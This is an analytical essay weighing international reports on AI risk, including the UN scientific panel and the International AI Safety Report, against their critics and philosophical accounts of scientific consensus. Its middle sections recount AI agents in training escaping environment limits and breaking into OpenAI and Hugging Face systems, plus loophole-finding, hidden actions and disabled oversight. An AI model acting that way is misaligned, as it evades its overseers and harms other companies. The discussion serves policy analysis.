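Catastrophic harm takes up a small part of the preliminary report. The members write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and give malicious use by novices as an example. They add that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as companies give agents more freedom to act. They don't estimate the size of that risk or mention human extinction.

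The panel is more cautious about biological weapons. It writes that studies show AI lowering the level of expertise people need to make them, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It lists this among seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Its mandate also excludes any military part of the subject.

The seven areas don't include loss of control. They are only examples, but the omission is odd because Bengio and his writers had said in their own report five months earlier that experts disagree about whether loss of control is even plausible. The UN Panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and its members did this much better for the economy. They set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold, and note that young American workers in jobs exposed to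 AI had fared worse while Danish studies found almost no effect. They explain roughly why economists disagree, but give no comparable account of the disagreement over loss of control.

Disagreement among the members is even less visible. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that agreement wasn't unanimous. Outsiders can't tell how many members, if any, had doubts about the passages on loss of control.

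The preliminary report also gives less independent support to Bengio's earlier work than it seems to. Its references list the 2026 International AI Safety Report twice, under different links, and the members cite it for several of their main safety claims, including the evidence dilemma and the public's need to rely mostly on developers' own assurances of safety. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents may think that two groups of experts reached it separately, when the second group partly took it from the first. The members also cite a 2015 paper for the claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. The claim is very probably right, but a paper written before today's language models can't show that these methods are still underdeveloped.

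*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar complaint about the section on cyberattacks. It objects that the section's account of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found many unknown software flaws, relies on two documents by Anthropic and one by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's project. The blogger calls this marketing, which is too harsh, because Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and knows how many flaws it had to fix. But the panel's members had warned that outsiders mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and here they relied on such results.

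### How officials and reporters presented it

Press coverage was more alarming than the panel's preliminary report. Le Poidevin's story for Reuters began with the warning that there are "no guarantees" AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The nearest sentence in the report is narrower: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." Such a violation need not be catastrophic, since an agent could violate an instruction by deleting the wrong file. Bengio also referred to what science "currently cannot guarantee" in a comment to reporters carried by GDN Online, so the press didn't invent the emphasis.

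UN officials went further than the panel's members. The members had only restated the evidence dilemma, but Guterres resolved it by telling governments "do not wait", and said that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said the realities in the report were now "independently verified". The members had done a useful review of existing research, some of it by the companies that sell AI, but reviewing research is not the same as verifying it.

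Another critique, Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that Bengio's focus on existential risk influenced how the panel's members define AI, as machines that perceive, learn and act. It argues that this definition hides the people who decide what the machines do, and that warnings about existential risk work as free advertising for the industry. The definition does leave people out, but elsewhere the members write that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards, and that AI's power to persuade people is "engineered, not inevitable".

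### The brief on a real incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief deals with a single event. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around the limits on their environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

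The panel's members infer that if an agent's goals conflict with what people intended, greater capability can make it better at finding loopholes and hiding what it has done. They also explain how training can produce such goals, and warn that failures can cross borders and that no company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. People stopped this activity, but the members think this doesn't show that people could stop more capable agents.

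The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It records disagreement better than the preliminary report does. The panel's members write that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss these outcomes as "highly unlikely", and that nobody has a reliable estimate (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). The members make no recommendations, but they describe how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger.

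In a more dramatic press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Bengio said there that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had "all three" come together in a real system. These are nearly the same three conditions as in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and meeting them outside a planned experiment is important evidence. But people did stop this activity. The agents were capable enough to do damage, but staying beyond anyone's control would take much more capability.

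Tucker and colleagues argue that the incident was a failure of security and oversight by OpenAI, not a malfunction of the agents. They say the company gave the agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its norms weakly, so a harmful shortcut became the logical route. In their view, a brief about misaligned agents helps OpenAI present its negligence as a technical mystery.

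This view is closer to the UN Panel's than it sounds. When an agent takes a harmful shortcut because its developer specified the goal badly, most safety researchers call that misalignment, and the *Science* paper describes the same mechanism. The UN Panel also concedes in its press release that the "immediate lesson" is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whom to blame and what to fix first. Better security would probably have prevented this incident, but it might not stop an agent that is better than its developers at finding security gaps, which is the case that worries the UN Panel.

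The critics have a stronger case about language. The members explain that they use words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour, not to imply a humanlike mind. Yet they write that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the notes an agent writes are only plausible text and reveal no intentions. Investigators can still learn from such notes if they help to predict what the agent does next. But the notes can't establish that the agents acted "willingly", and the members themselves had warned in July that researchers must check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer.

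Tucker and colleagues would prefer governments to rely on liability. They argue that a company that breaks into another's systems should pay for it, whatever anyone believes about extinction, so a government could act without settling the scientific argument. The panel's members call liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but say it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. Liability suits an incident like this one, where the company is identifiable and the loss is limited, much better than a catastrophe that bankrupts the company.

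### Bengio at the Security Council

Two days after the brief came out, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* made several of the demands that the members had avoided.

| | Brief, 21 September | Bengio's speech, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control | "real and imminent", although the future is "uncertain and debated" |
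| Liability | an established tool that raises difficult questions | developers should have to carry liability insurance |
| Next steps | practices in other industries, as options | licences for the most advanced AI, and proof of safety before training and before release |

Bengio had made similar demands two years earlier in the *Science* paper, where he called for licensing and for developers to show that their systems are safe. He also told the Council that the race between companies was a choice and "not a law of nature", and listed concentration of power as a global threat alongside misuse and loss of control.

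The word "imminent" in Bengio's speech is the hardest to reconcile with the brief. Bengio didn't specify what he meant by it. The evidence supports the word well if he meant further break-ins by AI agents, but if he meant a catastrophe, he was giving the Council a forecast that his colleagues had declined to make. A diplomat could easily have taken the claim for the UN Panel's view.

Bengio didn't mention the UN Panel in the speech or say that he was speaking for himself. The caption of the photograph above the article by Tucker and colleagues identifies him as the co-chair, which is probably how most people in the room saw him too. Members serve in a personal capacity, and forbidding a leading scientist to say what he thinks governments should do would make poor use of his expertise. But he was speaking at the UN, in the same week as the UN Panel's brief and partly about the same incident.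 He could easily have added a sentence separating the brief's findings from his own proposals.

He also has a professional interest in one of the remedies. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. In the speech he asked countries to work together on AI that is "safe by design" and said he was working toward that goal himself, but he didn't name LawZero. Under a published policy, a co-chair would be expected to mention such an interest, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and he may well have founded LawZero because he believed in the idea.

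### The dispute over conflicts of interest

On 25 September the British news site Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation into the UN Panel's funders and connections. It alleges that the "supposedly independent panel" has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies the panel had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the site raised the matter.

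No other news organisation appears to have independently confirmed the investigation, so for now it is one outlet's allegation. The acknowledgement in the headline could refer to a conflict that an expert declared before standing aside from the relevant discussion, which is routine in any field where the leading researchers and companies know each other. It could also refer to a conflict that an expert hid while influencing a finding, which would be a scandal.

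It isn't obvious which way such ties would push the experts. Somebody who had financed OpenAI might want the UN to go easy on it, but the September brief was about a serious failure at OpenAI and can't have been welcome there. If warnings about AI's power are good advertising, as some critics believe, the same donor might not mind. Since the ties could explain either a harsh report or a gentle one, readers can't tell from the text alone whether they influenced it. They would also need to know which members had which interests and who drafted each passage.

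A more basic complaint, which doesn't depend on whether Ahmed is right, is that the preliminary report names its donors without explaining how anyone manages their influence. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* made this point before his investigation appeared. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The report states that the UN Panel couldn't have done its work without them, but it doesn't say how much each gave. Unlike the *Science* paper, it also doesn't include declarations of interest by the members.

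As UN "experts on mission", the members have each declared that they won't take instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations cover their conduct. But the declaration doesn't cover subtler influence, such as when a scientist's laboratory depends on a donor whose preferences the scientist knows without being told.

Before the UN Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed letting up to three experts with ties to industry join each of the panel's working groups. It also suggested separate advisory councils for companies and for civil society, so that both could contribute without writing the findings. The UN did appoint people with private-sector backgrounds, but neither the preliminary report nor the September press release mentions a limit on how many can join any group.

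The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That leaves its members about five months to publish the rules Britain asked for in February, along with a list of their interests.

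## Which scientists disagree, and on what grounds?

The best-known critics of these documents mostly dispute what governments should infer from the evidence, not the evidence itself. Three of them, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Alondra Nelson, helped produce the International AI Safety Reports. Yann LeCun rejects the fear of extinction altogether, while at least one former adviser to the reports thinks the danger is much closer than described in any edition.

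### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates such as a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction are guesses. They say a government shouldn't restrict anyone's freedom because of them.

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by AI from past cases, as an insurer does by counting accidents among similar drivers, because nothing like it has happened. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these reveal little about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

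Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from theory. Thousands of small asteroid impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer with size, and data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No such theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and political decisions.

Personal judgements of the risk vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and spent months trying to persuade each other.

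| | A quarter of the group were below | Median | A quarter of the group were above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| General forecasters | almost zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past results don't show which forecaster to trust on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. This affects only about one question in a hundred, so it lowers that forecaster's average score by roughly 0.0001 points under a common scoring rule. Luck moves each individual score by about 0.3 points, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to show which of the two was better.

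This calculation overstates the problem because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, about events of every likelihood. An organiser could instead ask both only about rare events. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, when the true chance of each is one in a million, should expect about five to happen and will almost certainly see none. That would be enough to expose the overestimate. But the simpler version of the objection still holds, because skill at forecasting rare floods is poor evidence of skill at forecasting a technology that nobody has built.

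This objection mostly doesn't apply to the *Science* paper or the International AI Safety Reports, because none of them gives a probability of extinction. But the political principle behind it, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, still applies to them. Licensing AI development, as Bengio and his co-authors proposed in *Science*, would limit freedom in this way. Requiring companies to report accidents would limit it much less.

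As a reader pointed out beneath the essay, uncertainty undermines very low estimates of the risk as much as high ones. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, let alone that it is "likely to increase" the risk, as they claim. They also list many reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but omit the reasons why they might underestimate it, arguing that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in politics, but it doesn't help establish how large the danger is.

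Another reader raised a more awkward problem for people who quote a single probability of extinction from AI. Such a number mixes the danger with a guess about how people will respond, so a minister can't tell from it how much any particular measure would help. Astronomers can work out the chance of an asteroid disaster if nobody acts, and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no clear equivalent of doing nothing, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them.

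Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible if the range also includes high estimates. The automatic triggers proposed in *Science* come fairly close to meeting this standard, since they would impose little burden if AI progress stalled.

### AI as a normal technology

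Narayanan and Kapoor offered an alternative view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI will probably change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They count both of those as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them, with different limits on how fast each stage can happen. For example, a model that reads X-rays well in a laboratory still has to become a product that regulators approve and hospitals know how to use. These delays would give people time to adapt, and more and more of their work would consist of supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, meaning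 society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most clearly with the *Science* paper about what it takes to stay in control of AI. They write that it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Bengio and colleagues write that reliably safe AI "needs breakthroughs", and that governments may need extreme measures if the breakthroughs don't come.

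The history of electricity is good evidence that AI will take a long time to transform the economy. It is much weaker evidence about extreme risk, because a criminal who uses a model to write an attack doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were still in training and testing at OpenAI, so no customer had adopted them. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That seems right, because AI can look for ways around safeguards, which electricity could not do even though it also spread slowly.

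Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since described their thesis more modestly in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say its core is an account of how technology affects society, which they call "a very weak claim" and one that many readers find almost tautological. But a claim that weak can't support the conclusion that governments don't need drastic measures. That conclusion also requires the stronger prediction that AI won't suddenly start to improve much faster.

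In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) stated that condition openly. He defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. He said people should take this possibility seriously, though he wasn't losing much sleep over it, and that he and Kapoor were "not AI skeptics".

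In a note that September, Narayanan explained why he thinks an intelligence explosion is not close. Many companies already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their customers have gained. He expects research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over every task that someone can specify precisely and people keeping the work in between, which is hard to formalise. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people regular chances to check what AI is doing. A fully closed loop of self-improvement would remove the bottleneck, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

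Narayanan's emphasis has shifted significantly. In 2025 he and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and saw little use in planning for them. In 2026 he said that a closed loop of self-improvement could lead people to lose control, and that governments could regulate it. Bengio and his co-authors had asked governments to be ready to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared, and such a loop would surely qualify. The two sides still disagree about how near the danger is and how much governments should restrict before it arrives.

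*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes evidence published in November, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year, and that help from AI explained around 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio is sceptical, noting that Anthropic had the most useful evidence redacted and was about to sell shares to the public. The company did have a motive to look impressive, but METR had seen the redacted evidence when it made its estimate.

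The estimate doesn't refute Narayanan, since a doubling of pace with people still involved is far from a closed loop. But he had warned that automating work doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and at Anthropic it now seems to have done so, at least as measured by benchmarks. That makes his exception more urgent than it was in September.

### Present harms and who holds power

Alondra Nelson and Seth Lazar object to the choice of subject, because studying how AI might end humanity before studying how it already treats benefit claimants reflects a judgement about whose problems matter. In their 2023 *Science* editorial, they called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate to address critical questions".

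If a welfare office uses AI to decide claims, for example, a purely technical study would test whether the system follows its instructions. Their sociotechnical approach would also examine who wrote the instructions, whether a rejected claimant can appeal, and who profits from the contract.

Lazar doesn't dismiss future dangers. In November 2023 he co-organised a two-day meeting of AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. The meeting's report, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), presents AI safety as a way to reduce both present and future harms.

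Some people think this broader approach makes the word "safety" useless. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund complains that people are deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with the diversity of AI-generated pictures. He is right that these are different problems and that solving one may not help with the other. But that difference doesn't determine how much attention either deserves, and many present harms are far more serious than his example.

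In the author's version of the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future harms, because the two often share causes and solutions. They are partly right, since an auditor with full access to a model could check it for both racial bias and hacking skills, and one reporting system could record both kinds of failure. But space in reports and ministers' time are limited, so someone still has to choose which harms to prioritize.

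Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report, cutting the number of sections on "systemic" risks, which arise from AI's wide use across society, from six in 2025 to two. Deborah Raji, known for auditing AI systems for bias, and Emma Strubell, who measured the energy that language models use, were among the writers in 2025 but not in 2026.

The UN Panel then covered much of what Bengio's team had dropped, so the *Science* authors' answer holds better for the two reports together than for either one. Dividing the work this way is reasonable as long as governments read both, but the argument that the two kinds of harm share causes and solutions is a reason to study them together.

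Moving these subjects to the UN also didn't satisfy critics who care most about power. In the Tech Policy Press critique of the UN Panel, Salvaggio welcomes one sentence in the preliminary report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. But he traces official definitions of AI from 2019 to 2026, through the OECD and the EU to the UN, and finds that they gradually stop mentioning the people who build the systems. If legislators copy the definition, a law that describes AI as acting by itself may make it harder to hold a company responsible. However, most of the demands in the *Science* paper, including legal liability, are aimed at companies, so it can't fairly be accused of ignoring them.

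The charge that attention to extreme risk crowds out everything else is harder to support. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy debate in September 2026, and names two triggers: the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and the Hugging Face break-in. A break-in by AI agents at a real company is a present harm as well as a sign of a future one, so it fits poorly into a debate that treats present and future harms as competing concerns.

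Governments also seem able to act on present harms while scientists warn about later ones. Digital Watch reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said at the Delhi summit that almost every policymaker she met was very upset about harmful AI-generated images. Singapore had already passed a law requiring online services to remove such images once someone reports them. Teo worried that ministers would lose interest in AI safety if the discussion felt too theoretical. This is only one minister's impression, but it suggests that present harms are drawing attention away from distant ones in her region.

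### The wrong kind of machine

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called fears of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." He argues that language models don't really understand the physical world and can't reason or plan well enough to approach human intelligence, no matter how large they get. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI.

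The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar argument after several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) replies that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He thinks building one would take many more technical innovations, and that making language models larger won't be "nearly enough". He dismisses the idea that AI will supply those innovations itself, calling it a trope from the 1960s.

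The *Science* paper doesn't assume that language models alone will lead to powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "still lack important capabilities", that nobody knows how long these will take to develop, and that companies are working on new techniques. LeCun is trying to develop some of the missing capabilities. If he succeeds, his reason for thinking that powerful AI is far away will no longer hold. He could still argue that engineers can build limits into such machines from the start. That may be true, but it is a claim about safety research that hasn't been done yet, and Bengio and colleagues want companies to pay for that kind of research.

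AI can also be dangerous without matching people at everything. In Delhi, Bengio said that the idea of a single moment when AI reaches human level had become "kind of meaningless", because a system can be very stupid in some ways and already dangerous in others. For example, a model that can't load a dishwasher might still help someone make a virus.

The events of 2026 have weakened the stronger versions of this objection. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in chose their own steps, which is hard to do without some ability to plan. The idea that AI could improve itself is old, but that doesn't make it wrong, and METR's estimate suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. None of this proves that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, so Newport may still be right to doubt it.

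In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that people who expect superintelligence soon combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. He thinks they are right about the direction. A sceptic can agree with him and still doubt that a century of progress will fit into a decade. Williams also reasonably cites the *Science* paper as evidence that AI pioneers take the idea of superintelligence seriously.

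### Is the wording too mild?

The need for agreement could also make a warning weaker than it should be. If a large group has to accept every sentence, the most cautious members can remove whatever they find alarming. No prominent scientist seems to have publicly criticized the International AI Safety Reports for this, but some people close to the reports hold much starker views than the text contains.

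The clearest case is Paul Christiano, who was a Senior Adviser to the interim report and invented a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In November 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). The 2026 report says that some experts think loss of control deserves attention, but not that anyone with his background thinks it might happen within a year. Christiano wasn't commenting on the reports, and he may have been less worried when he advised on the first one.

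In Delhi, Bengio said that scientists who write official documents should claim only what they are "totally sure about", so that governments don't base decisions on false claims. Following this rule would tend to produce mild wording. He added that everyone has biases, including him, and that a group can catch its members when they go too far.

Bengio's rule protects well against false alarms, but not against missed warnings. Nobody can be totally sure that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, so the writers can only report that opinions differ. This sounds neutral, but a busy minister may well take it as permission to wait. The *Science* paper expresses more concern about missed warnings than about false alarms. Bengio could give more information by reporting the estimates that particular experts have published. This would still follow his rule, because the writers can be totally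 sure that those experts published them.

There is also evidence against the charge that the need for agreement weakens the warnings. The only objection a panel member has put on record came from Ireland's nominee, who thought the tone was too negative. The wording on cyberattacks and biological weapons also became stronger from one edition to the next as the evidence grew. The charge is most plausible for loss of control, where the evidence is thinnest and the experts disagree most.

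Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probability estimates like Christiano's, which is one person's judgement about an event without precedent. Anyone who accepts their argument should hesitate to complain that his number is missing.

### Critics inside the process

Narayanan and Nelson have been Senior Advisers to all three editions, and Kapoor helped write both full reports. Lazar and LeCun were not writers or Senior Advisers for either full report.

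According to Digital Watch, Nelson told the Delhi panel that she stays involved with the report because, under Bengio, it pays attention to a broad set of risks. She is most concerned about how these risks compound. She compared society to a car speeding along without seatbelts while people lose jobs, trust and control over their own decisions all at once. She considers a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI to be, in some ways, as important as a biological risk.

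Her praise for the report's breadth is surprising, because she gave it 17 days after the release of an edition that had dropped most of the sections on systemic risks. She may have been thinking of the whole series, or she may value the new section on human autonomy, a subject she mentioned several times. She had criticized the narrow safety agenda in 2023, but by 2026 she was defending the main safety report. She described it as a new institution that gives the world a common "ground truth", hoped it would produce "stronger political spines", and said that some kind of regulation was the necessary next step.

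Narayanan and Kapoor's participation is consistent with what they have written, though they don't appear to have explained it in the same way. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal, and a review that lists what researchers don't know serves that goal directly.

Some contributors had the skill and motive to spot exaggeration, and they were willing to return for another edition. This is useful evidence about the process, because a critic who thought it was a sham could have left and said so. Their participation doesn't show that they agree with the conclusions, since the disclaimer commits no contributor to the text.

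At least one claim in the 2026 report seems hard to reconcile with what Kapoor and Narayanan believe. The report calls it plausible that AI will match or exceed people at cognitive work by 2030. Less than a year earlier, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they had predicted slow change and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They might accept the scenario as a remote possibility, or they might have objected and been overruled.

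The critics' influence is just as hard to trace. The 2026 report has a section on building societal resilience, which the 2025 report lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor had made resilience their main policy between the two reports, and they may have argued for the section. But Bengio and colleagues had already called for research on resilience in the *Science* paper, so he could equally have wanted it himself. The reports don't record who wrote or objected to each passage, so outsiders can't tell whether the critics changed the text or only added their names to it.

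## Do these documents show a scientific consensus?

Scientists broadly agree that the risks of AI, including extreme ones, deserve more research. They don't agree that a catastrophe is likely, and they agree even less about which policies would prevent one. Neither the *Science* paper nor the 2026 report shows a consensus on either question.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller gives the example of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers wrongly agreed that excess acid caused them. A prominent scientist had seemed to refute the correct theory, that bacteria caused ulcers, and drug companies had little interest in reviving it because they earned more from antacids that patients took for years than from one course of antibiotics.

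Scientists sometimes present more agreement than they have. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves, and that the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller therefore asks what best explains an agreement. Knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when three conditions hold:

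- **Shared standards:** the experts accept the same kinds of evidence and mean the same things by their terms.
- **Varied evidence:** several different lines of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring evidence against it.
- **Social diversity:** people with different backgrounds and interests share the view.

Diversity matters because studies can agree for reasons other than knowledge. If many kinds of study all found passive smoking harmless, and it then emerged that tobacco companies had paid for every one, the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

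A consensus can meet each condition to varying degrees. If it fails to meet them, the claim may still be true and the experts may have excellent reasons for it, but their agreement doesn't give an outsider an extra reason to believe it.

There also has to be a consensus to test, though Miller doesn't require unanimity. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but universities teach that it does and the deniers have little standing in the field. Dissenters on AI catastrophe are in a much stronger position. LeCun shares a Turing Award with Bengio, and Narayanan advises Bengio's report. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Miriam Solomon recounts that the historian Naomi Oreskes answered people who publicly reject human-caused climate change by saying that they had not contributed to the peer-reviewed research on it. That answer wouldn't apply to LeCun or Narayanan, who have both contributed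 to peer-reviewed research on AI.

The disclaimer in the 2026 report, which commits no contributor to the text, is less of a problem than it seems. On Miller's account, a group can accept a claim as its joint position even if some members privately doubt it, as long as the members do accept it as the group's position. But because the Chair has the final say, a reader can't tell whether the contributors accepted a given sentence or the Chair overruled some who objected.

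### What medical consensus conferences achieve

Solomon, a philosopher of medicine, has studied conferences at which a panel of experts reviews the evidence on a treatment and issues a joint statement. According to Michael Wilde's review of Solomon's *Making Medical Knowledge*, Solomon found that the conferences tended to take place after researchers had settled the question, and that the summary of trials given to the panel largely determined its answer. Solomon concludes that these conferences are rituals for announcing results with authority, and that scientists resolve controversies by gathering more evidence.

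According to Miller's survey of the field, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Solomon judged that consensus statements from conferences of the US National Institutes of Health are premature if the evidence is insufficient and redundant if it is clear. In Solomon's view, a conference is useful only when there is enough evidence for a conclusion but not everyone can see that yet, and the institutes usually didn't hold their conferences at that point.

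By this standard, the value of the 2026 report varies by risk. Investigators had already traced real cyberattacks that used AI, so specialists hardly needed a joint statement to convince them, though ministers may have. For loss of control, most of the evidence came from staged experiments, so a confident statement would have been premature, and the report didn't make one. Biological weapons come closest to the point at which Solomon thinks a joint statement is useful. A model had outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but experts disagreed about how much that would help a novice.

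Wilde thinks Solomon underrates the panels. A drug trial may exclude many of the patients who will later take the drug, and a group with the right background knowledge may be good at judging whether the results apply to them. AI has a similar problem. A model might disable simulated oversight in a laboratory, but whether it would do something similar while working for a bank depends partly on how banks supervise their software, which AI researchers may know little about. A large and mixed panel could help judge this even if it produces no new data.

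### The *Science* paper and the 2026 report

The *Science* paper does poorly on varied evidence, although it cites work from many fields. Miller compares good evidence to a pattern that appears under several types of microscope, and so is probably not caused by a fault in one of them. In the *Science* paper, each piece of evidence supports a different step of the argument. Research on reward signals supports the claim that AI systems can acquire unintended goals, computer worms illustrate that software can spread beyond anyone's control, and economic competition is a reason to expect people to delegate too much to AI. If the evidence for one step is weak, the evidence for the others does little to strengthen it.

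Bengio and colleagues disclose that Song was president of Oasis Labs, that Darrell and Abbeel had each co-founded an AI company, and that Clune advised Google DeepMind. These ties count in the paper's favour, because the researchers who had them stood to lose something from the strict rules they were proposing, which makes money a poor explanation of why they agreed. A better explanation is that researchers who rejected the argument had no reason to join.

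The 2026 report drew on a far more diverse group, including nominees from 29 countries, companies that build AI, and several critics. On cyberattacks, it also comes fairly close to meeting Miller's other conditions. Security specialists largely agree about what counts as a break-in, and the evidence includes recorded attacks, competitions and laboratory tests. Much of this evidence comes from AI developers, which raises a milder version of the tobacco problem. However, a company has mixed motives for announcing that criminals use its product.

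The contributors don't seem to share standards of evidence on loss of control. Some researchers take forecasts of catastrophe seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor call them guesses. Under the UK government's rules, reports should acknowledge "where and why" experts disagree. The 2026 report identifies where experts disagree about loss of control, but it is hard to find out why without numbers or names.

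The report therefore passes the test best on its three core findings, about the pace of AI progress, the growing evidence of risk and the weakness of safeguards. A minister can reasonably rely on these. The test doesn't apply to the likelihood of a catastrophe, because the contributors didn't agree on a figure.

### How the IPCC does it

Although the IPCC inspired the rules for Bengio's report, the two procedures differ on most of the points that give a report its authority.

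| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | elected scientific leaders, from nominations by governments and observer organisations | the Chair |
| Who approves the summary | government delegates, line by line, in a meeting with the authors | the Chair, after comments from government nominees |
| Graded confidence terms | yes; "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90% | the rules set none |
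| Review comments | the IPCC publishes them with the authors' replies | not public |
| Dissent | authors describe scientific disagreements in the text, and governments can have objections recorded | under the 2024 rules, panel members could have objections noted in a footnote or appendix |

The AI reports are much faster to produce than IPCC assessments, which take five to seven years. The interim report took about six months. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow roughly 380-fold in five years, so a report on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that were no longer in use.

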